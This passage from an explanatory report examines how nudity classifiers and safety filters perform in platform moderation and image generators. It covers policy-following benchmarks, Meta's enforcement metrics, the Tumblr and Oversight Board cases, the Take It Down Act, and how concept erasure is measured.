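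Averaged over the five policies, LlavaGuard scored 44.2 out of 100 and ShieldGemma 2 scored 27.5. Qwen2.5-VL, a general model without this safety training, scored higher than both, at 48.7. To see why, Piao and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL on one policy at a time. The copy trained by ordinary supervised learning on the permissive policy labeled every picture safe under all five. The copy trained on the strictest policy improved from 70 to 84 on that policy but got worse on the most permissive one. Training with rewards for correct verdicts reduced this problem, but their best model averaged only 49.4 across the five policies, which is hardly distinguishable from the untrained model's 48.7 with so few pictures.

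Song and colleagues built a larger test from policies that organisations might plausibly use. It has 2,000 questions about 265 pictures, covering nudity and six other subjects. They measured how often a model judged a picture correctly under both a policy that blocks it and one that allows it, so a model that always gives a picture the same verdict scores 0.

| Model | F1 | Right under both policies | Seconds per picture |
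|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.196 | 1.6% | 0.28 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 0.361 | 4.5% | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.398 | 18.8% | 1.07 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.578 | 45.5% | 1.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.706 | 50.6% | 5.96 |
| PolicyShiftGuard, larger model | 0.769 | 72.1% | 0.16 |

The low scores of the two safety models suggest that they mostly stick to what they learned from their training data. The test puts ShieldGemma 2 at a disadvantage, because every question includes seven policies at once, one for each subject, and Google designed the model to check one at a time. The general models followed the policies better, and people gave the expected answer 89% of the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer general models since this test.

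PolicyShiftGuard is Song and colleagues' own model. They trained it on pairs of questions about the same picture, one with a policy that blocks it and one with a policy that allows it. Training penalises the model unless its score for "unsafe" is higher under the blocking policy by at least a margin *m*:

penalty = max(0, *m* − (*s*block − *s*pass)).

If *m* is 1 and the two scores are 2.0 and 1.5, the penalty is 0.5. Leaving this penalty out lowered F1 from 0.769 to 0.592, so extra training examples alone don't explain the improvement.

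Even this model's accuracy fell from 86% on policies it had trained on to 70% on new ones, where Gemini 3 Flash reached 78%. The evidence for nudity is thin, because the only new nudity policy was the medical one, which accounts for 66 of the 1,000 questions on new policies. Calvi and colleagues report an F1 of 0.913 for Shieldstral on new policies, but they tested it on text, so the result doesn't show how well it would apply a new policy to pictures.

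### Cost, speed and consistency

Qu and colleagues paid about $20 to classify 1,000 pictures with GPT-4V, which took about 50 minutes. At that price, a site with a million uploads a day would pay $20,000 a day, so they judged the model impractical for large collections. Smaller models have since made policy checks much faster. At the speeds in the table above, checking a million pictures one after another would take PolicyShiftGuard about 46 hours, GPT-5.4 12 days and Gemini 3 Flash 69 days. Companies can shorten the wait by running many checks in parallel, but they still pay for the computing.

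Reasoning at length before answering can help a model follow a policy, but it is slow. Song and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3.5 that was right under both policies 18.6% of the time when it answered at once, which took 0.12 seconds, and 29.8% of the time when it reasoned first, which took 13 seconds. When they trained PolicyShiftGuard to reason first, it became less accurate.

The wording of the question also changes the verdicts. GPT-4V's overall F1 on UnsafeBench was 0.61 when Qu and colleagues asked only whether a picture was safe, and 0.68 when they added definitions of unsafe content. It rose to 0.71 when they also told the model to forget its own definition. An organisation that rewords a rule only for clarity may therefore change which pictures it blocks.

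Written policies can also contradict themselves. Song and colleagues' museum policy allows medical and educational content but blocks exposed genitals outside art, cultural customs and sport. Their exact rule blocks an anatomy photograph, though a model or a person with only the text could reasonably allow it.

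## What moderation does with the result

Platforms decide what to do with a picture after a nudity detector classifies it. Most combine the detector with hash matching, human reviewers and an appeals process.

### From upload to appeal

Suppose someone posts a photograph to Instagram. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025), which EU law requires the company to publish, describes the checks that follow:

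1. Software compares the photograph with pictures that Meta has already judged to break its rules. If it finds an identical or nearly identical copy, Meta typically removes the photograph.
2. If nothing matches, a model estimates how likely the photograph is to break a rule. The system then leaves it alone, shows it to fewer people (Meta calls this demotion), removes it or sends it to a human reviewer.
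3. Reviewers give priority to severe violations, pictures that are spreading quickly and pictures that are likely to break a rule.
4. The person who posted the photograph can appeal. If Meta upholds its decision, they may be able to go to the Oversight Board, a panel that Meta set up and whose rulings on individual posts bind the company.

Meta also puts warning labels over some pictures, such as photographs of nude sculptures, and shows others only to adults. Meta's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026) describes a video of a woman in a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. Meta decided the video did not break its nudity rule and left it up for adults only.

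When reviewers remove a picture, they record which rule it broke. Meta uses these records to train its detectors and to add to its list of known pictures, so one reviewer's mistake can lead to the removal of every later copy. Meta therefore monitors how often people appeal and win, and rechecks an entry on the list if the numbers look abnormal.

### A threshold for each action

A wrong removal does more harm than a wrong warning label, so each action needs its own threshold. Let *p* be the chance that a picture breaks the rule, *b* the harm that an action prevents if it does, and *w* the harm that the action causes if it doesn't. Acting is better than doing nothing when the expected benefit, *pb*, exceeds the expected harm, (1 − *p*)*w*, which means when

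*p* > *w* / (*w* + *b*).

Suppose that removing a harmless picture does nine times as much harm (*w* = 9) as removing a forbidden one prevents (*b* = 1). The platform should then remove a picture only if the chance that it breaks the rule is above 90%. Blurring prevents less harm, because some people will tap to see the picture, but blurring a harmless picture by mistake only makes viewers tap to see it. If *b* is 0.5 and *w* is 0.1 for blurring, the threshold is about 17%.

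The option to blur also raises the threshold for removal. At a chance of 92%, the expected net benefit is 0.92 − 0.72 = 0.20 for removal and about 0.45 for blurring. With these numbers, removal is better than blurring only above about 95%.

| Action | Cost of a mistake | Suitable threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | The person loses the post and has to appeal | Very high |
| Age restriction | Teenagers can't see a harmless picture | Medium |
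| Reduced reach | Fewer people see the picture, and the person who posted it may not notice | Medium |
| Blurring | Viewers have to tap once | Low |
| Human review | A reviewer spends time on a harmless picture | As low as staffing allows |

The harm an action prevents also depends on the picture. For a suspected image of child sexual abuse, *b* is so large that a platform can justify acting on weaker evidence. A small *w* also lowers the threshold, as in Google's early search filter.

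The formula requires a real probability, so a platform first has to test the detector on its own pictures, as users of open_nsfw do. Meta does something similar before it launches a new detector. It runs the detector without acting on the results, records what the detector would have done, and has people check those decisions on current posts.

Meta's figures for Instagram in the EU show that people appeal removals far more often than demotions. In the first half of 2025 Meta removed 1.70 million posts for adult nudity and sexual activity and demoted 1.85 million. People filed 364,143 appeals against the removals but only 489 against the demotions. A likely reason is that people rarely notice a demotion or don't think it worth an appeal. Demotions probably aren't much more accurate than removals, since Meta reversed 53% of the demotions that people challenged and 59% of the removals.

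### Why platforms automate

Platforms could not search for nudity by hand. People post hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram every quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Reviewing even 100 billion of them at ten seconds each would take about 600,000 people working full-time. Meta has about 4,600 reviewers for content that needs no knowledge of a particular language, which includes most nudity.

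Automation is also fast, which matters because a picture can spread within minutes. Snap's *India* (2026) gives a median of 0.8 minutes between detecting sexual content and taking final action, over 88,443 cases in one month. This excludes any time the content was online before detection. Instagram, where people review every legal notice from EU users, took a median of 29 hours to act on those notices. Some of the notices raise harder questions, such as defamation, so automation explains only part of the difference.

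The third argument is that looking at abuse all day can harm reviewers, for whom Meta pays for counselling and a 24-hour support line. Once a person has identified an abuse image, hash matching can remove later copies without anyone looking at it again. The victim also benefits, because fewer strangers see the picture.

These arguments are stronger for automated searching than for automated final decisions. Software carried out 92% of Instagram's 1.70 million nudity removals in the EU. Having people check each removal for a minute would have taken about 28,000 hours, the work of roughly 30 full-time reviewers for six months. Meta could afford that, but reviewers would have to look at more sexual pictures, and a platform would have to hide each picture until someone reviewed it or lose the advantage of speed.

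### What Meta's figures measure

Meta's best-known measure of its detectors is the proactive rate, the share of the content Meta acted on that it found before any user reported it. Meta's *Proactive rate* gives figures as high as 99% in some categories. Business Standard reported a rate of 99.6% for 1.8 million items of nudity on Facebook in India in 2021.

The proactive rate can be very high even if the detector misses most nudity. Suppose people post 10,000 forbidden pictures, and Meta removes 1,000 of them, 990 before anyone reports them. The proactive rate is 99%, but Meta has caught only 10% of the forbidden pictures. Now suppose Meta also removes 500 harmless pictures that nobody has reported. The proactive rate rises to 99.3%, although a third of the removals are wrong. Writing about hate speech, Facebook (2021) said that the rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

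The rate also depends on how Meta counts. According to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments*, in late 2022 the company stopped counting a removal as proactive if a user had reported the content before Meta acted. In 2023 it stopped treating the comments under a reported post as reported, which raised the rate for several kinds of violation. The rate can also fall while moderation improves. It fell in a range of policy areas in early 2025, partly because Meta had changed its enforcement to make fewer mistakes, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025).

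Meta considers prevalence more informative. Prevalence is the share of all views that go to forbidden content, which Meta estimates by having people label a random sample of views. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at 0.07–0.08% for nudity on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, down from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025. Meta attributes the fall to large language models, which found violations that its older systems had missed.

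Some of the fall may come from a change in measurement. In March 2026 Meta announced that its next reports would use AI to help measure prevalence. If this AI misses the same pictures as the models that look for violations, prevalence will look lower than it is. Human labelling also affects the figure. Prevalence on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, which Meta put down to better training for the reviewers who label the samples.

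Neither measure counts wrong removals. Meta's *Precision* describes how the company estimates them by having people re-examine a sample of the content it acted on and calculating precision. In mid-2026 precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, averaged over all rules. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives a similar figure, one wrong removal in ten, and adds that Meta wrongly removed fewer than one in 1,000 of all items. The second figure is lower mainly because most posts are harmless and no detector flags them. Automated errors can also rise suddenly, as they did late in 2025, when a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives.

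Precision may well be lower for nudity than for other rules. The table shows removals and appeals on Instagram in the EU from January to June 2025.

| Rule | Removals | Appeals | Restored after appeal | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 1,702,347 | 364,143 | 215,448 | 59% |
| Hateful conduct | 1,443,511 | 217,371 | 34,975 | 16% |
| Bullying and harassment | 851,416 | 140,573 | 28,834 | 21% |
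| Violence and incitement | 795,894 | 107,074 | 19,960 | 19% |

Meta restored about one post for every eight it removed for nudity. This only roughly indicates the error rate, because some appeals concern earlier removals, and Meta notes that it doesn't restore every post removed by mistake and that not every restored post had been removed by mistake. But nudity accounted for 12% of the removals under all rules and 39% of the posts restored after an appeal. Meta's indicator of errors, the share of automated actions that it later reverses, was 4.1%. That figure is an average across every rule on both Facebook and Instagram, so it doesn't show the much higher rate for nudity.

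### Tumblr's ban

Tumblr, a blogging site, had long allowed pornography and was popular with artists, sex workers and gay and transgender people. In 2017 it introduced a Safe Mode, which hid sensitive pictures from people who didn't want to see them. In November 2018, Apple removed Tumblr's app from its store because of child sexual abuse material on the site. Tumblr said that it checked uploads against an industry database of known images, but that an audit had found some that were not yet in the database.

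On 3 December 2018 Tumblr's chief executive, Jeff D'Onofrio, announced that the site would ban adult content from 17 December. The ban covered photographs and videos of human genitals and "female-presenting nipples", and any depiction of sex acts, including drawings. Tumblr made exceptions for breastfeeding, childbirth, health, art and political protest. D'Onofrio said that Tumblr would use software to find adult content, that people would help train and check the software, and that there would be mistakes.

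Tumblr's detector made mistakes from the start, flagging design-patent drawings of boots, cartoons and pictures of fully clothed people. Tumblr hid flagged posts from everyone except their posters, who could ask for a human review. Many users had years of posts to check.

When Tumblr only hid sensitive pictures from people in Safe Mode, a low threshold for flagging them was reasonable. After Tumblr banned such pictures, a false alarm hid the picture from everyone. The ban's exceptions for protest and health also depended on context that a picture may not show.

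The analytics firm SimilarWeb counted 521 million visits to Tumblr in December 2018 and 370 million in February 2019, a fall of 29%, or about 21% per day because February is three days shorter. The ban may not explain all of the fall, but many users had announced that they would leave because of it. Verizon, which owned Tumblr, sold it in August 2019 to Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com. In 2022 Tumblr agreed with New York City's human rights commission to improve its appeals and have an expert check its software for bias. That November it allowed nudity again, with labels, but kept the ban on explicit sex acts.

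### Breast cancer photographs on Instagram

In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted a pink picture to Instagram for "Pink October", a campaign to raise awareness of breast cancer. It showed eight photographs of symptoms, with descriptions such as "ripples" and "wounds". Five showed uncovered female nipples, and in the other three the nipples were out of view or behind a hand. A classifier trained to find nudity removed the post, although the rules of Instagram's owner, Facebook (now Meta), expressly allowed nipples for "breast cancer awareness". The user appealed to the company without success, then took the case to the Oversight Board.

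The Oversight Board selected the case on 1 December 2020, according to Meta's *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity*. Facebook then restored the post, called the removal a mistake, and asked the Board to drop the case because the two sides no longer disagreed. The Board refused, arguing in *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* that the user and the company only had to disagree when the user had exhausted Facebook's own appeals. Otherwise, Facebook could avoid any ruling by correcting the mistakes the Board pointed out. The post had also missed the whole October campaign.

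Facebook wanted the Board to consider only whether the post should be up, not whether a person or a program had removed it. The Board disagreed, and ruled against the company on 28 January 2021. It found that the software had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer", written in Portuguese at the top of the picture. The Board concluded that inaccurate software is likely to restrict women's expression more than men's, because the rules treat male and female nipples differently. It accepted that platforms need automation to find possible violations, but objected to using it without human oversight.

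Facebook said it removed sexual imagery by default to keep out nonconsensual pictures and pictures of minors, a reason Meta still gives. The Board agreed that these aims are legitimate and may require quick automated removal. But it wanted Facebook to pursue them through its separate rules on sexual exploitation, and to tell users when it had removed a picture for that reason, instead of enforcing the adult nudity rule too widely.

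Monteiro, Martins and colleagues (2021), in *InternetLab’s comment on Oversight Board case 2020-004-IG-UA*, told the Board that the removal was not an isolated incident. They work for a Brazilian research institute. The Board recommended that Facebook:

- improve its detection of text in pictures
- tell users when software has removed a post
- let users appeal to a person against automated nudity removals
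- regularly check a representative sample of automated removals
- publish the number of automated removals under each rule and the share it reverses after human review.

In July 2021, Meta deployed a better method for recognising text about breast cancer. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* reports that between 25 February and 27 March 2023, the change helped send 2,500 more posts to human reviewers instead of removing them automatically. Meta doesn't say how many of these the reviewers allowed. The change uses the text to choose a milder action, so it didn't require a more accurate nudity detector. This is sensible when the picture alone isn't enough to decide.

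Meta now regularly publishes precision estimates from samples, and its EU report gives the number of automated removals under each rule. But Meta publishes the share of automated actions it reverses only as an average over all rules, so the public still can't see that share for nudity.

### Detection on the user's phone

Platforms can't check pictures on their servers if people send them with end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. A phone can still check a picture before encrypting it or after decrypting it. Companies have built detectors that do this and warn people without reporting the result to anyone else.

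Apple released Communication Safety in December 2021 for children's accounts. If a child receives a nude photograph in the Messages app, the phone blurs it, warns the child and suggests ways to get help, but the child can still view it. The phone gives a similar warning before a child sends a nude photograph. Apple had first planned to notify parents if a child under 13 viewed or sent one, but dropped this after critics warned that it could expose gay and transgender children to hostile parents. Apple later extended the feature to videos and other apps, and offers adults an optional version.

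Instagram announced a similar feature for private messages, nudity protection, in April 2024. It is on by default for teenagers, blurs nude pictures that they receive, and reminds people who send them that recipients can take screenshots. The detector runs on the phone, so it also works in encrypted chats, and Meta doesn't see the pictures unless someone reports them. Google announced Sensitive Content Warnings for its Messages app in October 2024. The feature blurs nude pictures and asks people to confirm before sending or forwarding one. It is on by default for under-18s, and adults can turn it on.

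All three systems use a mild action, so they can use a low threshold. Meta estimates precision for public posts by sampling them, but the companies can't do that here because they don't receive the pictures. They have to rely on test collections and complaints, and a person who taps through an unnecessary blur has little reason to complain.

In its December 2025 strategy on violence against women and girls, the British government set the aim of making it impossible for children in the UK to take, share or view nude images, and said it would work with technology companies on this. At first, it did not legally require phone makers to act. Blocking a camera is much harsher than blurring a message, and a mistake could stop a teenager from photographing a rash for a doctor. Phones would also have to distinguish adults from children, so adults would probably have to prove their age.

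*A Review of the Gaps and Opportunities of Nudity and Skin Detection* (Tariq, Razi and colleagues, 2019) covers 45 papers on algorithms that might help prevent sexting among adolescents. Every algorithm worked on pictures that already existed in digital form. Tariq and colleagues suggested detecting nudity in the hardware, before a device stores the picture. They also found that most of the papers didn't consider what should happen after detection, and urged developers to work with researchers who study how people use technology.

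### Whether users need detection

Detection lets people avoid seeing unwanted nude pictures they are sent, but a platform can also do this without software that recognises nudity. According to Meta's *2024-2025 Annual Online Safety Report for Facebook* (2025), Messenger has limited message requests to text since June 2023, so strangers can't send any pictures, including harmless ones, until the recipient accepts.

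For people who choose to send nudes, the main risk is that the recipient keeps the picture and passes it on. A detector on the sender's phone can only warn them about this beforehand. The warning is useless to adults who already know the risk, even if the detector correctly identifies the nudity. They might benefit more from disappearing messages or apps that block screenshots, though a recipient can still photograph the screen with another phone.

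Samper and Ferreira (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed tools for sharing nudes more safely. They examined 10,026 search results and cross-references, and surveyed the features of operating systems and 52 dating, messaging and social network apps. They found a wide range of proposals and features but no technique that dealt with every threat, and concluded that safer sexting "goes far beyond nude detection".

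Detection helps most when a warning can still change what someone does. For example, a teenager whom a blackmailer is pressuring for a picture might see a warning and decide not to send it. Testing this would require measuring how often people change their minds after a warning and whether they are better off later, neither of which can be judged from the detector's accuracy.

### Consent and the Take It Down Act

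Qiwei, McDonald and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Sociotechnical Stack* that consent can be missing when someone creates, obtains or distributes an intimate picture. Consent doesn't show in the pixels, so a law can't sensibly require platforms to find nonconsensual pictures by their appearance.

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, relies on reports instead. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic fakes, and requires platforms that host users' content to set up a process for removal requests. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to do this. A request has to:

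- carry the signature of the person in the picture, or of someone acting for them
- identify the picture and help the platform find it
- state that the person believes in good faith that the picture was published without consent
- include contact details.

The platform then has 48 hours to remove the picture and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces these duties.

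The request therefore supplies the fact that the software can't detect, and hash matching then finds copies of the image. The duty to look for copies covers only identical ones, although perceptual hashing could also find edited versions. A different photograph from the same evening needs its own request.

Victims can also act before a picture appears online. StopNCII, a service for adults, creates a hash on the victim's own device and shares only the hash with participating companies. In February 2023, Meta and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US nonprofit, launched a similar tool for young people's images, called Take It Down. It is separate from the Act of the same name and two years older. Qiwei and colleagues point out that StopNCII depends heavily on which platforms take part. A victim also needs a copy of the picture to create a hash, which someone filmed by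 a hidden camera may not have.

Before the Act, many American victims relied on copyright law to have pictures removed. Qiwei and colleagues note that this works only if the victim took the picture and can prove it, and only on websites that respond to such requests. The Act applies regardless of who took the picture, so it also helps people photographed by a partner or a stranger.

Critics of the Act, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worry about false removal requests. The Act doesn't require proof that consent was missing. It protects platforms from liability if they remove a lawful picture in good faith, but a platform that leaves a picture up risks a penalty. With 48 hours to decide, removing the picture is the safer choice for the company, even if the request comes from someone who wants to silence an adult performer or a journalist. A nudity detector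 could help identify requests about pictures that show nothing intimate, but if the picture is nude, it could not tell a victim's request from a false one. Unlike copyright law, the Act gives the person who posted the picture no right to a counter-notice.

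## Filtering image generators

A social platform sees a picture only after someone has made it. The developer of an image generator can act earlier, because the generator learns from pictures the developer chose and draws new ones on request. Filters and detectors do four separate jobs for such developers:

- They remove nude pictures from the training data, so that the generator learns less about naked bodies.
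- They screen the user's written request, or prompt.
- They check the finished picture before the user sees it.
- They measure how often a generator produces nudity, so that developers can compare one version with another.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes several uses of classifiers, including filtering training pictures, blocking generated ones and comparing versions of the model. Each use tolerates different errors. A developer with billions of training pictures can throw out many harmless ones, while a user notices every harmless picture that a filter blocks. A detector that misses half of all nudity can still be useful for comparing versions, as long as it misses the same share in each.

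### Removing nude pictures before training

LAION tagged each picture in its largest collection, LAION-5B, for sexual content and left the filtering to whoever trained on it. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes the first detector built for this. LAION searched an older collection for pictures whose embeddings lay close to keywords for five classes, such as "neutral" and "porn", and trained a convolutional network on them. On 5,000 pictures checked by hand, the network caught 96.45% of the NSFW ones and wrongly flagged 7.96% of the others. If 1% of web pictures were NSFW, about nine in ten of the pictures it flagged would be harmless.

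LAION's older collection of 400 million pictures used only the labels "UNLIKELY", "UNSURE" and "NSFW". The English part of LAION-5B instead has a probability between 0 and 1 for each picture, so users can choose their own threshold. According to *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), LAION reported 96.1% accuracy for these scores on 3,000 hand-labelled pictures. The scores ignore captions, and some pictures with scores below 0.5 had hateful captions. LAION has since reissued the collection without 2,236 links to suspected child sexual abuse material. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) says LAION found these links by matching hashes.

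Stability AI used LAION's embedding classifier to filter the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022. It set the threshold at 0.1, which excluded even pictures the classifier rated as very probably safe, such as one with a score of 0.15. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) reports that the new model was better at drawing buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes, but that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", and users had to work harder to get good pictures of people.

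*Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) helps to explain this. It tested the same classifier at a much more lenient threshold of 0.7. The classifier flagged one of 11,685 pictures without people, but 834 of 11,106 harmless web pictures of people, or 7.5%. A threshold of 0.1 would flag all of those and probably many more. A strict setting therefore removes almost no landscapes from a generator's training data, but many pictures of people. Within weeks of version 2.0, Stability AI released version 2.1, which it had trained further on data from a less aggressive filter, and reported better anatomy and hands.

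Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, defended removing sexual pictures from the training data. Fortune (2022) reported that he told users the company had to choose between stopping people from generating images of children and stopping them from generating pornography. A moderator of a chat group for AI-made erotic art objected that nobody stops an artist's brush from drawing anything. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests* reports Mostaque's reply that no critic had given a good reason to publish a model that can depict both children and NSFW content. His argument is strongest for an open model such as Stable Diffusion. People run it on their own computers, where the company can't screen requests or check results, so filtering the training data is the only safeguard the company fully controls.

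OpenAI kept DALL·E 2 on its own servers but still filtered its training data strictly. It explained in *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* that developers can always add data later, but making a model forget is much harder. The company started with a few hundred examples for each forbidden category, then improved its classifiers. To reduce false alarms, people labelled pictures that the current classifier had flagged. To reduce misses, OpenAI looked for nude or violent pictures that the classifier got wrong, searched the whole collection for similar ones, and had people label those too. The final filter removed about 5% of the data, most of which did not break OpenAI's rules.

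The filter also affected the gender of the people the generator drew. OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier generator, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy drew more men than women, and the filtered copy drew almost only men. OpenAI counted words in the captions and found that the filter had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. The company suggested that the difference may come from the web showing women in more sexualised settings and from bias in the classifier itself.

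OpenAI corrected for this by giving some of the remaining pictures more influence in training. A second classifier estimated, for each picture, whether it came from the filtered or the unfiltered collection, and OpenAI used the weight

weight = P(unfiltered | picture) / P(filtered | picture).

If the classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection, its weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so it counts as if it appeared four times. This brought the frequencies of "woman" and "man" back to within 1% of their original levels. Weighting makes the remaining pictures of women count for more, but it can't restore the variety of the removed ones. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent pictures and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation, partly to keep more pictures of women.

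### Screening the request

DALL·E 3 receives its prompts through ChatGPT, which can refuse a request. A text classifier and lists of blocked words also screen for messages that break OpenAI's rules. ChatGPT then rewrites the prompt, for example to remove the names of public figures. None of these steps uses a nudity detector, because no image exists yet.

OpenAI found that a prompt predicts poorly whether the picture will be safe. Its first attempt at training a classifier for finished pictures assumed that prompts flagged as unsafe would produce unsafe pictures, but many of those pictures were harmless. An early version of DALL·E 3 also sometimes generated suggestive pictures from prompts that a text filter would let through, such as a picnic in the park or a woman with a shocked expression. Companies use several filters at once for this reason and because people find ways around every kind.

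### Checking the finished picture

The best-known safety checker is the one that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, supplies with Stable Diffusion 1.5. It uses CLIP to turn the finished picture into an embedding and compares this with 17 stored embeddings of phrases. Each phrase has its own threshold, such as a cosine similarity of 0.18 for "sexual" and 0.19 for "explicit content". If the picture's similarity to any phrase exceeds that phrase's threshold, the user gets a black image.

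The developers published the 17 embeddings without the phrases behind them. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022) identified 15 of the phrases exactly, and the research team later learned that one of LAION's public code repositories contained the whole list, with nothing to link it to Stable Diffusion. Leu and colleagues still described the concepts as unrevealed in 2024. All 17 phrases concern nudity or sex, so the checker does not filter violence. Three more phrases, which the checker treats separately, describe children.

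Leu and colleagues measured how often the checker flags harmless photographs. It flagged 1.1% of pictures without people, 1.2% of pictures of people from one collection, and 4.7% of those from a second collection that included more varied web pictures. The false alarms included sausages, bananas and doughnuts. In the doughnut pictures, the hole influenced the result most. The two other detectors in the audit flagged none of the pictures that showed only food, so the false alarms probably come from comparing pictures with phrases. Adding phrases to the list catches more nudity but cannot reduce false alarms and may increase them.

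For DALL·E 3, OpenAI instead trained a classifier to detect "racy" images, which could include nudity or sexual content. The classifier was a small network on top of CLIP's embeddings. The table shows how the classifier improved as OpenAI changed its training and use.

| Change, added to those above it | Racy pictures caught, early users' data | Racy pictures caught, 64 hard cases | Harmless pictures wrongly flagged |
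|---|---|---|---|
| Labels taken mostly from the prompts | 73.5% | 1.6% | 22.3% |
| Better training settings | 83.0% | 10.9% | 16.9% |
| Labels corrected with a Microsoft detector | 89.8% | 37.5% | 9.6% |
| More corrected data | 92.5% | 48.4% | 10.6% |
| Pasted patches | 92.5% | 64.1% | 10.4% |
| Three views of each picture | 93.9% | 78.1% | 10.4% |

Many of the hard cases had only a small offensive area, and the first classifier caught just one of the 64. To teach it to look at details, OpenAI took 100,000 harmless pictures and pasted a racy picture over a fifth of each. A classifier could learn from these that any pasted patch is racy, so OpenAI also made copies with a harmless patch in the same place. The last change was for pictures that aren't square, where the classifier now scores three square sections and keeps the worst score.

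A false positive rate of about 10% would be annoying if it applied to ordinary requests, but a developer's test usually contains more borderline pictures than people ask for. OpenAI made false positives less disruptive by not always refusing the request when the classifier flags a picture. The system can instead draw the picture again from the same prompt, using the classifier to steer each step away from racy results. On prompts chosen to provoke unintended racy pictures, the rate of such pictures fell to 0.7%. OpenAI also uses output classifiers in its evaluations, so if it measured this rate with the same classifier, the 0.7% leaves out any racy pictures that classifier can't recognise.

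### Counting nudity after concept erasure

Concept erasure changes a generator after training to stop it from producing an unwanted concept, such as nudity. If a user asked for a nude woman wading through a stream, an ideal erasure would make the generator show her wading in clothes, and its pictures of anything else would stay the same. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* compares ten methods. One of them, ESD, retrains part of the generator until a prompt with the unwanted concept has the same effect as an empty prompt. Others change less than 0.4% of the generator's internal numbers and take under a minute, while the slowest method takes about seven hours.

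Researchers usually test an erasure by giving the same prompts to the original generator and the altered one, then running a detector on both sets of pictures and reporting how far the number of detections fell. Most use NudeNet for nudity. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023) say they chose it because a general classifier of offensive pictures had seen hardly any nudity in training, and Stable Diffusion's own safety checker raised too many false alarms. They counted only exposed genitals, a much shorter list than the one in *SHIFT*. The number of "nude" pictures reported for a generator therefore depends on what each paper counts as nudity.

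*Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* tested NudeNet on photographs from NudeNet's own collection, pictures from LAION and pictures made by Stable Diffusion. On an even mix of nude and other pictures, about 99% of the pictures NudeNet flagged were nude, but it flagged only 50–57% of the nude ones.

The researchers then made the task easier. They chose 300 clearly recognisable pictures from each of the three sources and checked by hand whether the detector found six kinds of exposed part. The appendix calls the program "Nude Detector", but a footnote links that name to NudeNet's code, so it is the same tool. The text gives its accuracy as 68% to 73%. Here accuracy means the share of nude pictures in which it found at least one part. The accompanying table has a lower figure for one source:

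| Source | Nude pictures with at least one part found | Items missed | Items falsely reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet's collection | 68% | 21.1% | 0.1% |
| LAION | 58% | 24.8% | 0.1% |
| Stable Diffusion | 73% | 11.9% | 0.7% |

The percentages understate the share of body parts that were missed. They are shares of 1,800 items, six kinds of part for each of 300 pictures, whether or not a picture showed that part. One person can show at most four of the six, since two are specific to men and two to women. If each LAION picture showed one person, there were at most 1,200 parts to find, and NudeNet missed 446, more than a third.

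### What the errors do to a claimed drop

Suppose researchers generate *N* pictures, of which *n* are nude. If the detector has a detection rate *d* and a false positive rate *f*, it flags

*dn* + *f*(*N* − *n*)

pictures. For pictures from Stable Diffusion, the larger test implies that *d* is about 57% and *f* about 0.2%. If the original generator makes 800 nude pictures from 1,000 prompts, NudeNet flags about 456. The table shows three things that could happen after an erasure.

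| What the altered generator does | Nude pictures left | Pictures flagged | Drop reported | True drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a tenth as many nude pictures; error rates stay the same | 80 | 47 | 90% | 90% |
| Makes half as many, but NudeNet recognises them only half as often | 400 | 115 | 75% | 50% |
| Makes none, but NudeNet wrongly flags 30.5% of the pictures | 0 | 305 | 33% | 100% |

In the first row, NudeNet misses the same share of nude pictures before and after erasure, so the reported drop is right, even though nearly twice as many nude pictures remain as the researchers counted. The second row could happen if erasure leaves blurred or distorted bodies that NudeNet recognises less well. The third row uses NudeNet's false alarm rate in *VisualErase*.

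A large reported drop in nudity after erasure can be real even though NudeNet has a low detection rate. But erasure may also change the pictures in ways that alter the detector's error rates. Hand-labelling a few hundred pictures from both the original and the altered generator would show whether this had happened. Without that check, a difference of a few percentage points between two erasure methods means little.

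The researchers who tested NudeNet also built a replacement, a small classifier on top of CLIP, which caught 92–99% of the nude pictures in their tests. They trained it on pictures from the same three sources as the test pictures, so it may do worse on others. By its count, most of the ten methods do remove nudity effectively. But when the researchers ran a separate program that detects people, they found that one of the methods left people out of the picture in up to 39% of cases. A nudity count treats those pictures as complete successes, because a picture without people contains no nudity.

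### Grok and sexualised pictures of real people

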